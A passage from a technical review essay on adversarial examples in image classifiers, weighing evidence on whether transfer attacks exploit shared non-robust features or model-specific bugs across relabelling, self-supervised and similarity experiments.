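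The two readings are largely compatible. Wallace describes how information passes from correctly labelled photographs to the surrogate, and then through the surrogate's labels and perturbations to the new network, while the hypothesis concerns what that information is. The distillation account leaves open which of the surrogate's patterns the new network learned and whether they predict the class of new images. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, at least some of them do. Nakkiran's result fits as well, since a network that distils a model's quirks will learn those quirks.

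Wallace's experiments weaken the inference that a network that learns from wrong labels must be learning non-robust features. From a model's ordinary mistakes, a network may learn something like a green background, which is visible and which a small perturbation would not remove. The evidence for fragile patterns comes from the other parts of the shifted-label design, where the perturbation has a length of at most 0.5 and everything visible points to the wrong class. Wallace is right that the perturbations "are not necessary to enable learning", but Ilyas and colleagues had claimed only that they are sufficient.

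Wallace also ran a toy experiment that raises a harder problem. He placed 32 random points in a square, gave each a random label, and trained a small network that fitted all 32. Then he moved each point by up to 0.12 in each direction until the network changed its answer, and trained a second network on the moved points with the new answers as labels. The second network classified 23 of the 32 original points correctly. (Guessing would do that well about 1% of the time, and this was a single run.) Because the original labels were random, there was no predictive pattern to learn. The second network had recovered part of the decision boundary that the first one formed by memorising those labels. The experiments on photographs avoid this problem only because their test images were new to both networks. If the first network had merely memorised its training set, the second could not have learned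 anything from it that helped classify new images.

### Training without labels

If a perturbation passes on what a surrogate has learned, its patterns may depend on how the surrogate was trained. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* tests this by changing the training method. It starts from an analogy with backdoor attacks, in which someone adds a meaningless mark to the training images of one class and the classifier learns to output that class whenever the mark appears. The mark predicts the label, but nobody would call it a real feature of the class. Li and colleagues therefore proposed that a truly useful feature should help under several kinds of training, including training without labels.

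They compared supervised training with three methods that learn from unlabelled images. In contrastive learning, a network learns to give similar outputs to two randomly cropped or recoloured copies of the same image and different outputs to different images. In masked-image modelling it fills in hidden patches of an image, and in a diffusion model it removes noise that the experimenter has added. After this training, Li and colleagues froze the network, trained a linear classifier on its outputs with labels, and measured accuracy on the test set. The relative usefulness of a modified training set is the ratio

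$$\frac{\text{accuracy after training on the modified images}}{\text{accuracy after training on the original images}}$$

with the same training method above and below the line.

Li and colleagues made the modified images with the same activation-matching procedure that produced the robustified set. For the non-robust set, they matched the activations of a standard network and limited the change to an L2 norm of 0.5. On CIFAR-10, the robust set had a relative usefulness of at least 0.791 for every method. The non-robust set scored 0.433 under contrastive learning, and its lowest score was 0.307, under one of the two generative methods. Guessing is right 10% of the time, so even a useless set would score 0.1 or slightly more.

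On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the gap was wider. The non-robust set had a relative usefulness of 0.645 under supervised training, 0.141 with a diffusion model and 0.074 under contrastive learning. The robust set scored 0.880, 0.861 and 0.775 respectively. Li and colleagues give 0.134 as the lowest value for the non-robust set, which conflicts with the contrastive figure. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

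This conclusion depends heavily on their definition of a useful feature. In the 2019 framework, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and a pattern can do that without being easy to discover in unlabelled images. In the non-robust set, the visible photograph is unrelated to the label, and the perturbation is tiny by comparison. Labels direct supervised training to the perturbation. A network trained to match two crops of the same picture, or to fill in its missing patches, can reduce its loss much more by encoding the visible content. The linear classifier must then predict the label from a representation of an unrelated photograph. Low accuracy may mean only that training without labels misses the faint pattern, which can still predict the class.

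Li and colleagues also ran the experiment in the opposite direction, and this version is harder to explain away. They made non-robust sets by attacking the self-supervised models, starting from random noise, then trained on these sets with each method. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10.

| Model attacked to make the set | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked-image | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
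| Contrastive | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked-image | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Diffusion | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

Even with labels, supervised training reached at most 18.7%. The patterns that influence a self-supervised model therefore seem to be mostly different from those that a supervised classifier can learn and use on clean images. However, the attacks targeted a particular photograph rather than a class. They made the perturbed input resemble that photograph to the model, or let the model reconstruct it, so class information entered only indirectly. The advantage of staying within one method is also uneven, since contrastive learning did almost as well on the masked-image set as masked-image modelling did.

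Li and colleagues predicted from this critique that adversarial examples would transfer poorly between training methods. They computed examples on three supervised networks with different architectures (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-V3) and on the self-supervised models with linear classifiers attached. The training method affected transfer much more than the architecture did. Attacks transferred well among the supervised networks but poorly between training methods, even when the supervised and contrastive models were both ResNet-50s.

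Part of that barrier comes from the attack. In another test, Li and colleagues attacked a classifier through the full contrastive objective, at an L-infinity budget of 4/255, and its accuracy fell from 78.5% to 70.3%. When they dropped the random crops and the extra output layers that contrastive learning uses, accuracy under attack was 59.8%. When they only pushed the network's representation of the perturbed image away from that of the original, it was 33.2%. An attack on the classification loss reduced it to 0.8%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between methods is not absolute.

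A version of the hypothesis is consistent with these results. Engstrom and colleagues had already acknowledged that some predictive patterns may be learnable only by certain architectures, and the same may be true of training methods. Li and colleagues rule out the simpler version, in which the data contain one set of non-robust features that any accurate model will learn. The premise that independently trained models learn similar non-robust features can then be applied confidently only to models trained in similar ways, as all the models in the original experiments were.

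### What the theory attributes to the data

The proofs by Kumano and colleagues that a network can learn from perturbations bear on this dispute because they show which parts of a perturbation come from the data and which from the model. Their cleanest result requires the images to be nearly perpendicular and the perturbation budget to be very small. With d input values and N images, the budget can be at most of order √(d/N), while the usual L2 budgets grow like √d. For 50,000 images, the usual budgets are about 220 times too large, ignoring constants.

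In *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, which assumes a very wide hidden layer in place of these restrictions, Kumano and colleagues allow any budget and any training time, and the attack is an ordinary single gradient step. For the simplest loss function, the perturbation of image n then points, up to the sign set by the intended class, along

$$\frac{T}{N}\sum_{k} y_k\,\Phi(x_n, x_k)\,x_k \;+\; \xi_n$$

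Here T is the surrogate's training time, the sum runs over all training images, each with a label y of 1 or −1, and Φ is a positive weight that is larger for training images more similar to image n. The remainder ξ comes from the surrogate's random starting weights.

The sum is the part of the perturbation that comes from the data. The weight Φ depends only on the two images and the activation function (the non-linear function applied in the hidden layer), so two such networks trained on the same images have exactly the same sum, even if they start from different random weights. The remainder comes from the model and differs between the two networks. Its size stays roughly constant, while the sum can grow in proportion to T√d, so with longer training and larger images the perturbation depends more on the data and less on the particular network.

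As in the paper on perpendicular images, the perturbations reinforce one another in training, while the randomly labelled photographs underneath mostly cancel out. Kumano and colleagues found that more input values always help the new network agree with the surrogate. Larger budgets, more images and longer training also help, but only up to a point. The new network needs more examples when the perturbations are added to photographs than when it sees the perturbations alone, because the photographs add noise that grows with the number of input values.

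An experiment tested this on artificial data much like the 400 weak coordinates, with each input value drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.3y and variance 1. The networks agreed more as the number of input values increased.

In these theorems, "the data" means the training set, including its accidental patterns, and the formula holds whatever the labels are. In the paper on perpendicular images, one artificial dataset was random noise with random labels, so nothing in it could help to classify new inputs. Kumano and colleagues added perturbations to 10,000 other noise inputs and trained a new network on them. This network gave 63% of the original inputs their arbitrary labels when each input had 100 values, and 99% when each had 10,000. The experiment is a larger version of Wallace's 32-point experiment, and the result fits his reading, since the theorems guarantee only agreement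 with the surrogate. The evidence for useful features still comes from tests on new photographs.

The theory has a mixed record on real images. It predicts that networks trained on perturbed noise will agree with the surrogate more closely than networks trained on perturbed photographs, but the noise-trained networks scored only 26% to 33% on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and about 10% on CIFAR-10, which is no better than guessing. Kumano and colleagues suggest that noise may be too unlike natural images for a network to learn anything from it that carries over. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs with the same kind of L2 perturbation and random wrong labels scored 77.1%, so the underlying photograph evidently matters to a deep network in a way the theorems do not describe.

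Both papers describe perturbations as pixel-by-pixel sums of training images. But a ResNet builds intermediate features over many layers, and Kumano and colleagues say that their analysis captures only low-level features. The assumption about width is a further limit, because a network whose weights hardly move during training does not form new features. Two such networks share the data's part of the perturbation because the theory fixes in advance how each compares images. Deep networks learn how to compare images during training, and what they learn may differ between runs, architectures and training methods.

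## The link between learning from perturbations and transfer

In the relabelling experiments, a network trains on the surrogate's perturbations. In a transfer attack, the target model trains on ordinary images and receives the perturbations only afterwards. If the hypothesis is right, the better an architecture learns to classify clean images from a surrogate's perturbations, the more easily those perturbations should fool a network of that architecture trained on ordinary images, because the architecture can use the surrogate's features.

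### Five architectures

Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, Inception-v3, ResNet-18, DenseNet and ResNet-50, taking two measurements for each architecture:

1. They trained a network on the shifted-label set made with a ResNet-50 and measured its accuracy on ordinary test images.
2. They measured how often adversarial examples computed on the ResNet-50 fooled a network of the same architecture that had gone through standard training on the original images.

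The example with 400 weak coordinates shows what the hypothesis predicts. Suppose the surrogate averages 200 of them, and another architecture can only use a set of 200 that has k in common with the surrogate's. In the shifted-label set, where the assigned label t is the opposite of the true one, an L-infinity attack of 0.2 adds 0.2t to each of the surrogate's coordinates. The k shared coordinates then point to t, while the architecture's other 200 − k still point to the original class. A network trained on these inputs gives the shared coordinates positive weights and the others negative ones, which is backwards for clean data. Its accuracy on clean inputs is

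$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.1\,(2k-200)}{\sqrt{200}}\right)$$

This is 7.9% when the two sets have nothing in common, 50% when k is 100, and 92.1% when they are identical. An ordinary network that averages the same 200 coordinates misclassifies the same share of the surrogate's adversarial examples, so in this example the two measurements are equal for every k.

If an architecture shared only a flaw with the surrogate, such as a fragile coordinate with no predictive value, it would have a high transfer rate but low accuracy.

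Ilyas and colleagues published their results only as a scatter plot, so these values are approximate. Accuracy after training on the shifted-label set ranges from about 25% to 50%, and the transfer rate, counting any error, from about 60% to 100%. Of the five architectures, VGG-16 is lowest on both measures and ResNet-50 highest. At Nakkiran's suggestion, they repeated the comparison with targeted attacks, counting only cases where the target model output the intended class. These rates were lower, on a scale from 0 to 80%, but they also rose with accuracy. The targeted version is the better test because the shifted-label set trains a network to output one particular class in response to a perturbation, whereas a target model can make an unspecified error for many reasons.

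Five architectures are a small sample. If the two measures were unrelated, they would rank all five in the same order once in 120 tries. However, one of the five is a ResNet-50, the surrogate's own architecture, which we would expect to do well on both measures under almost any explanation. Without it, two unrelated rankings of the remaining four would agree once in 24 tries.

The architectures also differ in how closely they resemble the surrogate, ResNet-50. ResNet-18 and DenseNet, like ResNet-50, have skip connections, which pass a layer's output directly to later layers. VGG-16 and Inception-v3 do not, and they are the two lowest on the plot. Similar architectures may learn similar useful features, as the hypothesis requires, but they may also share quirks that have nothing to do with the data. Shared quirks alone can't explain the plot, because they wouldn't teach a network to classify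 clean images. A mixture of the two could explain it, with the useful features raising the accuracy and the quirks accounting for much of the transfer rate.

Another possibility is that some architectures learn better from any difficult training set. This would explain the differences in accuracy, but it would make those architectures easier to fool only if the same ability also led them to pick up more fragile patterns from ordinary images. They would then be vulnerable to attacks from many surrogates, and we could learn little from the plot about what they share with ResNet-50 in particular. The published comparison used only ResNet-50 as the surrogate, so repeating it with VGG-16 could help to settle this. VGG-16 should move towards the top on both measures if the hypothesis is right, whereas the ranking should stay roughly the same if general ability explains the results.

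The accuracies are also uncertain. The original ResNet-50 result and the replication by Crawford and colleagues differ by ten points, a large fraction of the spread between architectures. Ilyas and colleagues list only one set of training settings for this dataset. If those settings suited ResNet-50 best, the plot understates what the other architectures can learn.

The comparison of training methods in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* also fits the trend, since poor learning from a supervised network's non-robust features coincided with poor transfer. However, the training method may affect both learning and transfer for other reasons.

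### An attack designed not to transfer

Nakkiran changed the attack instead of the architecture. He wanted adversarial examples that fool one network and no others, so that he could see whether a new network would learn anything from them. The network under attack, f, was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. He trained ten more ResNet-18s on the same data from different random starting weights, f₁ to f₁₀, and used PGD to lower the combined loss

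$$L(f, x, c) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y)$$

where c is the intended class and y the correct one. Lowering the left-hand term makes f output the intended class, and lowering the sum keeps the other ten networks on the correct class. If a pattern makes all the networks see an airplane, the two terms pull in opposite directions, so PGD is left with changes that affect only f.

He then tested the images on a new ResNet-18 that was not among the ten, counting only answers that matched the intended class. He also built a shifted-label set with each attack and trained a new network on it. Each attack took 10 steps, with a budget of 8/255 for L-infinity and 2.5 for L2. The table gives each new network's accuracy on clean test images, scored against the correct labels and against the shifted labels, where a picture of a dog counts as a frog.

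| Attack | Fools f | Transfers to a new network | Trained on the set: correct labels | Trained on the set: shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Combined loss, L-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Combined loss, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The combined loss was almost as good as PGD at fooling f, but its examples almost never transferred. A transfer rate of 0.8% is close to none, because a network that is 95% accurate, with its errors spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, would assign 0.6% of clean images to any particular wrong class. Nakkiran found it surprising that the examples also failed to transfer to networks outside the group of ten. If every network relied on its own fragile patterns, avoiding those of ten networks would not have prevented transfer to an eleventh.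 Networks with the same architecture and training images must therefore share most of what makes PGD attacks transfer between them, whether those are useful features or common flaws.

The networks trained on the non-transferable examples learned the shifted labels, much as a person would, so their accuracy on the correct labels was far below the 10% expected from guessing. The control experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, which used an adversarially trained surrogate, had almost the same outcome. The perturbations from the combined loss were therefore about as uninformative to a new network as perturbations that contain few non-robust features of the intended class.

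### Whether the result fits the trend

In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues treated this as further evidence for the hypothesis. They added Nakkiran's dataset to the plot of five architectures and wrote that the point "fits neatly onto the trendline". Models learn nothing from the perturbations of an attack that does not transfer, as the trend would suggest.

The new point is weaker evidence than it appears. The five original points all have accuracies above about 25%, while Nakkiran's networks scored under 3%. A point so far from the rest largely determines the fitted line, so it would be close to almost any line fitted to all six. The new point also comes from changing the attack while keeping the architecture fixed, whereas the original five compare architectures under one attack.

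Nakkiran's ordinary PGD results are a fairer test because their accuracies lie within the range of the original points, though they fit less well. His L2 run has an accuracy of 33.2%, in the lower half of the range in the comparison with intended classes, but a transfer rate of 82.5%, beyond the last mark on that plot's scale. This is probably because his perturbation budget was five times the 0.5 that Ilyas and colleagues used to build their sets. A larger perturbation transfers better without necessarily helping a new network learn more, so a single trend line can't fit all attacks.

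The L-infinity run also raises a problem for another argument in the reply. Engstrom and colleagues reasoned that if PGD added only slight traces of non-robust features to the images, a network trained on shifted labels would mostly follow the visible content, whereas their own network mostly followed the perturbations. In Nakkiran's L-infinity run, the network followed the visible content more, by 40.4% to 23.7%. By Engstrom and colleagues' reasoning, the perturbations in that run contained only slight traces of non-robust features, yet they transferred to the intended class more than half the time. How much a new network relies on the perturbation rather than the visible content is therefore a poor guide to how well the perturbation transfers.

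The design of the combined loss is a more serious difficulty. Its sum over the ten networks rewards removing airplane patterns from a picture of a dog, but it also rewards making the picture more dog-like to those networks. In the shifted-label set, this picture is labeled "frog", so the attack may strengthen the link between dog patterns and the wrong label. The clean accuracy of 2.5% could then mean either that the perturbations contained no useful patterns of the intended class, or that they contained some but the strengthened patterns of the original class outweighed them.

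Nakkiran mentions an alternative that avoids part of this problem. It subtracts the other networks' average gradient towards the intended class from the gradient of f towards that class, and follows the result. He found that this works well for small budgets but that the combined loss is easier to optimize at larger ones. He gives no relabelling results for the alternative.

The replication by Crawford and colleagues helps answer this objection, although they did not present it that way. They used the combined loss to build a random-label set and a shifted-label set. With random labels, extra dog patterns in a dog picture have no systematic relation to the label, so they can't teach a wrong rule. If the perturbations still contained useful patterns of the intended class, a new network could learn them, as it does from ordinary PGD examples.

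| Set | PGD: clean accuracy | Combined loss: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 62.0% | 11.3% |
| Shifted labels | 33.4% | 7.8% |

The network trained on random labels scored 11.3%, close to guessing, so the combined loss probably removes nearly all the patterns that a new network could learn. This is stronger evidence for Nakkiran's result than his own shifted-label experiment. The extra dog patterns may still account for some of the low transfer rate, since they help any other network recognise the dog.

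It is less clear whether the result shows that features cause transfer. The combined loss acts directly on other networks' responses to make the transfer rate low, and the finding is that learnability disappears too, as the hypothesis predicts. It would be more informative to find an attack that transferred well but whose examples contained nothing useful for a new network to learn, because the transfer would then have to come from something other than useful features. Neither the comparison of five architectures nor Nakkiran's attack provides such a case, and neither was meant to find one.

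### Vulnerability from memorised labels

Nakkiran also constructed a dataset of noisy black and white images with 10% wrong labels, on which a ResNet-18 becomes extremely fragile even though a simple linear rule is robust. After one pass through the data, the network is robust because it has learned to separate black from white. It becomes fragile later, as it fits the wrong labels, because it can only label one black image "white" and nearby black images "black" if its output changes steeply over short distances. Nakkiran found that both the pixel noise and the wrong labels are necessary for the effect.

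Changing every pixel by 0.01 reverses the trained network's answer on almost every test image. This change has an L2 norm of only 0.55, whereas two black images, which differ only by random noise of up to 0.1 per pixel, are about 4.5 apart. The attacker therefore does not have to move an image anywhere near a mislabelled training image. Fitting the wrong labels made the network sensitive across the whole region, including where the labels were right.

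Engstrom and colleagues drew a different lesson from the same dataset. They noted that standard networks do not become vulnerable on it without label noise or overfitting. They see this as support for the claim that the data plays a part in vulnerability, since the same kind of network is vulnerable on CIFAR-10 images. Both readings are reasonable, because the dataset shows that memorisation alone can make a network vulnerable, and it also suggests that memorisation is not needed on ordinary photographs, where useful but fragile patterns exist.

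The missing experiment for transfer is to train two networks on different samples of these images and attack one with perturbations made for the other. The noise in the mislabelled images is independent between samples, so fragility caused by memorising that noise should mostly not transfer. Two networks trained on the same 10,000 images would have the same wrong labels to memorise and might well become fragile in the same directions, so attacks could transfer between them without any predictive pattern in the data.

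### Scoring individual adversarial examples

Nakkiran's examples are unusual by design, so it is unclear how many ordinary PGD examples resemble them. Crawford and colleagues set out to measure this with a score based on how far an attack moves the output of four similarly trained networks, the same score they used for the robustified set.

Writing $\bar f$ for the average output of the four, x for the original image and x′ for the adversarial one, the score is

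$$\frac{JS\big(\bar f(x),\, \bar f(x')\big)}{\text{average } JS \text{ between clean images of the two classes}}$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares two lists of class probabilities and is zero when they are identical. The denominator adjusts for the networks' overall confidence, since more confident networks give outputs that are further apart. Crawford and colleagues interpret a score near 0 as a sign of an adversarial bug, which exploits a quirk of one network, and a score near 1 as a sign that the attack changed features.

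They attacked ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 with 100 steps of targeted PGD and scored only the examples that changed the attacked network's prediction. The table gives the share of these examples that scored below 0.05 for a standard network and an adversarially trained one.

| L-infinity budget | Standard: accuracy under attack | Standard: scores below 0.05 | Adversarial training: accuracy under attack | Adversarial training: scores below 0.05 |
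|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 51.4% | | |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 32.3% | | |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 10.4% | 78.8% | 29.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.1% | 61.6% | 26.1% |
| 16/255 | | | 14.2% | 18.1% |
| 32/255 | | | 1.4% | 2.3% |

With the smallest budget, half of the successful attacks on the standard network barely affected the other networks. At 8/255, a common budget in this research, almost no successful attacks had so little effect on the others. Crawford and colleagues conclude that an attacker often needs a smaller change to exploit a bug than to reverse a feature, and that gradient attacks switch to features once the budget is large enough. The pattern was similar for a ResNet-18 trained on SVHN, where the share of successful attacks that barely affected other networks fell from 22.3% at 3/255 to 0.6% at 8/255.

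The percentages can mislead because they are shares of successful attacks only, and the number of successful attacks changes with the budget. The standard network's clean accuracy was 94.1%, so at 1/255 the attack fooled it on about 28% of test images that it had classified correctly. Half of these were near-untransferable, which is roughly 14% of all test images. That figure rises to about 29% at 3/255 and falls to about 10% at 5/255. At 5/255, the adversarially trained network has a larger share of low scores than the standard network, but so few attacks on it succeed that they make up under 3% of its test images. This agrees with the conclusion of Crawford and colleagues that adversarial training protects against bugs as well as making features more robust.

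The evidence that attackers switch from bugs to features is weaker. The score can rise with the budget even when the perturbation's make-up stays the same. In the example where two models share 50 of their 200 weak coordinates, an attack of 0.2 on one model gives the other an error rate of 24%, and an attack of 0.4 raises this to 50%. In both cases, a quarter of the coordinates the attack moves are shared, but the larger attack moves them further. Some of the low-scoring examples at 1/255 may be attacks on shared features that are large enough to fool the network they were computed on but too small to change the other networks' outputs much.

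### What the score can establish

A low score means that other networks hardly react to an adversarial example, which is almost the definition of an example that does not transfer. Because the score measures how well an example transfers, it can't provide independent evidence that features cause transfer. Crawford and colleagues would have learned nothing new by finding that high-scoring examples transfer well.

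They justify the score by linking it to two properties that examples should have if they use patterns in the data. First, a new network should be able to learn from the examples, which they tested by replicating Nakkiran's experiment. Second, the examples should survive the random flips, crops, slight rotations and colour changes applied to the training images, because training with these changes encourages a network to rely on patterns that the changes leave intact.

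To test this second property, they made two sets of adversarial examples at a budget of 16/255, one with ordinary PGD and one with the combined loss. They then applied the random changes to both sets and ran the attacked network on them again. The network still assigned the intended class to 95.1% of the PGD examples, but to only 3.9% of the combined-loss examples, and it classified 85.7% of the latter correctly. The combined-loss examples seem to depend on a precise arrangement of pixel values that a small shift or rotation destroys.

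This test is valuable because it involves only the attacked network, so its outcome isn't defined by transfer. But the combined loss confounds this test too. It strengthens the evidence for the correct class, at least as measured by other networks, and that evidence may restore the correct answer once a random change breaks the part that fooled the attacked network. An example that exploits a bug without this reinforcement might return to the correct class less often. Crawford and colleagues add that the test depends on how strong the random changes are and requires a network trained with them.

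Both justifications compare ordinary PGD examples with examples made specifically not to transfer. Neither compares low-scoring and high-scoring ordinary PGD examples, although the table above depends on that distinction. A direct check would be to make separate relabelled sets from the low-scoring and high-scoring examples of one PGD attack, then train a new network on each. If the score measures the use of features, the network trained on the high-scoring set should be much more accurate on clean images. Equal accuracy would mean that the score measures something else.

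The choice of comparison networks is a further limit, because they differ from the attacked network only in their random starting weights and so can share its flaws. Crawford and colleagues assume that networks with different starting weights converge to similar decision boundaries because they use the same predictive patterns. They expect this assumption to fail for some architectures and datasets. They also describe bugs and features as the ends of a continuous range.

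### Sharp minima

Crawford and colleagues plotted the loss for the intended class around some adversarial examples, moving in two random directions away from each. The loss rose about as gently around high-scoring examples as it does for the correct class around natural images, but it rose steeply around low-scoring ones, so a small random change was enough to undo the attack. This fits the result with the random flips and crops. It also resembles the behavior on Nakkiran's black and white images, where the network's output changes steeply because it has fitted noise.

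They then asked whether training could remove the steepness. Sharpness-aware minimization is a training method that adjusts a network's weights so that the loss stays low even after the worst small change to the weights themselves:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left( \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} L(w+\epsilon, x, y) \right)$$

This has the same form as adversarial training, but it perturbs the weights instead of the image. In a ResNet-50 trained this way with ρ = 0.3, the share of successful attacks scoring below 0.05 fell from 51.4% to 9.2% at a budget of 1/255, and from 32.3% to 8.0% at 3/255. The network was also more accurate under attack than the ordinary one, with 79.1% against 66.5% at 1/255 and 7.5% against 3.7% at 3/255. At 5/255, both had an accuracy of 0.7%.

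Yihao Zhang and colleagues suggested in 2024 that sharpness-aware minimization, like adversarial training, makes a network learn more robust features. To test this, Crawford and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation that moves shared features far enough to fool the network. They computed the attack's direction from the group of similarly trained networks and checked whether it fooled the attacked network. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 length of the perturbation was 0.38 with both ordinary training and sharpness-aware minimization, but 1.61 with adversarial training. The average L-infinity lengths, in the same order, were 0.013, 0.013 and 0.051 (about 3, 3 and 13 steps out of 255). On SVHN, sharpness-aware minimization again brought no gain, with an average L2 length of 0.59 compared with 0.65 for ordinary training. Sharpness-aware minimization therefore seems to leave the fragile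 features unchanged and to remove mainly the attacks that affect only one network.

If that is correct, standard networks have two weaknesses, fragile features and a steep loss, that training can change separately. The fragile features determine whether a perturbation transfers to other networks, and the steep loss allows attacks that work on only one network. This fits the intermediate claim that most transfer of standard attacks comes from non-robust features, while bugs explain some of the attacks that fail to transfer.

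However, the four networks that Crawford and colleagues used to score attacks on a network trained with sharpness-aware minimization were also trained that way. This allows another explanation of the scores. If the method makes networks with different starting weights more alike, attacks on one will affect the others more, and the scores will rise even if the attacks exploit the same weaknesses as before. Scoring the attacks on ordinary networks as well would help separate this effect from a change in the weaknesses exploited. A flatter loss may also change which perturbations PGD finds, which matters for the choice of surrogate.

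## Whether independently trained models rely on the same features

Non-robust features can explain transfer only if separately trained models learn similar features. The relabelling experiments hardly test this premise, and Crawford and colleagues assume it in the score they use to separate bugs from features. The simplest evidence for it is in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of adversarial example research, which shows two logistic regression models that learned similar weights from different subsets of the MNIST 3s and 7s, and so have similar adversarial examples. But logistic regression usually has one best set of weights for a given training set, and that set is nearly the same for two large samples from the same source. Deep networks can fit the same images equally well in many different ways, so researchers have to measure how similar their features are.

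### Overlap in predictions and representations

The most direct measure is the agreement rate, the share of inputs that two models assign to the same class. On clean images it is a poor guide to shared features, because two models that are each right on 95% of images must agree on at least 90%, whatever features they use.

In the example with 400 weak coordinates, two models that average different halves of the coordinates share no features, yet they agree on 85.5% of clean inputs.

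A common alternative is to compare representations, the activations that an input produces in a chosen layer. Linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA, does this for a whole set of inputs. The experimenter records the activations of both networks in two matrices, R and R′, with one row per input and one column per unit, subtracts each column's mean, and computes

$$\text{CKA}(R, R') = \frac{\|R'^{\top}R\|_F^2}{\|R^{\top}R\|_F\,\|R'^{\top}R'\|_F}$$

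where the subscript F denotes the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. If each network has a single unit, CKA is the squared correlation between the two units. For the two models that average different coordinates the correlation is 0.67, because both averages follow the label, and CKA is 0.44. With 100 coordinates in common it is 0.69.

Haydn Jones's blog post *a better index of similarity* illustrates the same problem with two networks, one with a unit that detects cats' ears and the other with a unit that detects cats' tails. Photographs that show a cat's tail usually show its ears too, so the two units activate together and CKA rates the networks as similar. Jones's remedy is the procedure that Ilyas and colleagues used to build their robustified set. Starting from a picture of a toucan, gradient descent changes the pixels until the tail-detecting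 network responds as it does to a particular picture of a cat. The resulting toucan has a cat's tail but no cat's ears, so the ear-detecting network does not respond to it.

Such images are called inverted images. In the example with weak coordinates, they would reduce the CKA of the two unrelated models from 0.44 to zero, if the starting input is equally likely to come from either class. *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All* (Jones, Springer and colleagues, 2022) reports an average CKA of 0.67 between pairs of nine architectures on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and much lower similarity on inverted images. Jones and colleagues concluded that researchers had overestimated how similar different architectures are.

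Inverted images can also understate how much two networks' features overlap. An inverted image from a network with standard training looks almost exactly like the starting picture, and only a faint perturbation carries the other class's features. If the starting picture shows a toucan, a second network responds to the visible toucan as well as to the perturbation, so its representation of the image may stay close to that of a toucan even if it has learned some of the same fragile patterns.

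Representation measures also sometimes give conflicting results, even on whether networks that differ only in their random starting weights learn similar representations, as Ding, Denain and Steinhardt found in *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing*. The results also depend on which layers are compared. Balogh and Jelasity (2023) point out that final layers are easy to match because they depend mostly on the shared task of sorting inputs into the same classes.

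Transfer itself can also be used to measure similarity. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022) compares 69 ImageNet architectures by how well attacks transfer between them, and finds that changing the architecture affects similarity more than changing the starting weights, learning rate or weight decay. This helps map which models share weaknesses, but it can't show that shared features cause transfer, because it defines similarity as transfer.

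### Fragile parts of visible patterns

How much two models' features overlap may depend on what the non-robust ones respond to. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, by Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, distinguishes three kinds of feature. Type A features are robust and respond to things people recognise, such as the shape of a dog. Type B features are fragile and respond to small, predictive parts of those things, such as the texture of the dog's nose. Type C features are also fragile, but respond to dataset artifacts unrelated to the visible object. Springer and colleagues argue that many non-robust features in standard networks are Type B, and describe these as entangled with robust features.

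An artifact of collecting or compressing one set of photographs would be missing from another, so attacks on Type C features should transfer badly between models trained on different sets. Attacks on features such as noses and whiskers should transfer better because these appear in both sets.

To test for Type B features, Springer and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on random-label and shifted-label versions of CIFAR-10, which teach mainly non-robust features. They then used an adversarially trained network to make inverted versions of the test images, in which only that network's features should predict the label, and tested the ResNet-50s on them. If the ResNet-50s can classify these images, the non-robust features they learned must respond to something within the robust patterns.

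The table gives accuracy in percent. Each heading shows the L2 budget used to train the network that produced the test images, and a budget of 0 means standard training.

| Network tested | Ordinary test images | Budget 0 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.1 | 58.3 | 79.9 | 75.1 | 69.2 | 56.3 |
| Adversarially trained, budget 1/2 | 86.5 | 9.9 | 18.2 | 70.5 | 86.5 | 70.0 |
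| Trained on random labels | 46.8 | 38.8 | 23.3 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 21.4 |
| Trained on shifted labels | 21.9 | 31.8 | 11.1 | 12.8 | 14.3 | 13.2 |

The network trained on random labels scored 21% to 23% on the images made from robust networks, about twice the 10% expected from guessing. Some of this could come from robust feature leakage, so Springer and colleagues included shifted labels. Robust features should push the accuracy of a network trained on shifted labels below 10%, but it scored 11.1% to 14.3%.

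This result supports entanglement only narrowly, with a margin of one to four percentage points. A network trained with a budget of 1/16 is only slightly robust, so its features may themselves be fragile at larger budgets. The relevant figures are therefore those for budgets of 1/4 and above, which exceed chance by about three or four points. They are a lower limit, because the misleading robust features counteract the fragile ones in this test. A parallel experiment on nine ImageNet classes gave 21.8% to 24.4% with shifted labels on images made from robust networks. Springer and colleagues compare this with a chance level of 11.1%, which is the right baseline only if the nine classes are equally common, and they are not in the version used by Ilyas and colleagues.

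Entanglement explains why models trained on different photographs might share fragile features, since the photographs show the same kinds of objects. But as Springer and colleagues themselves point out, a dog has many small parts that identify it, so one network may learn the texture of the nose while another learns the edge of the ear.

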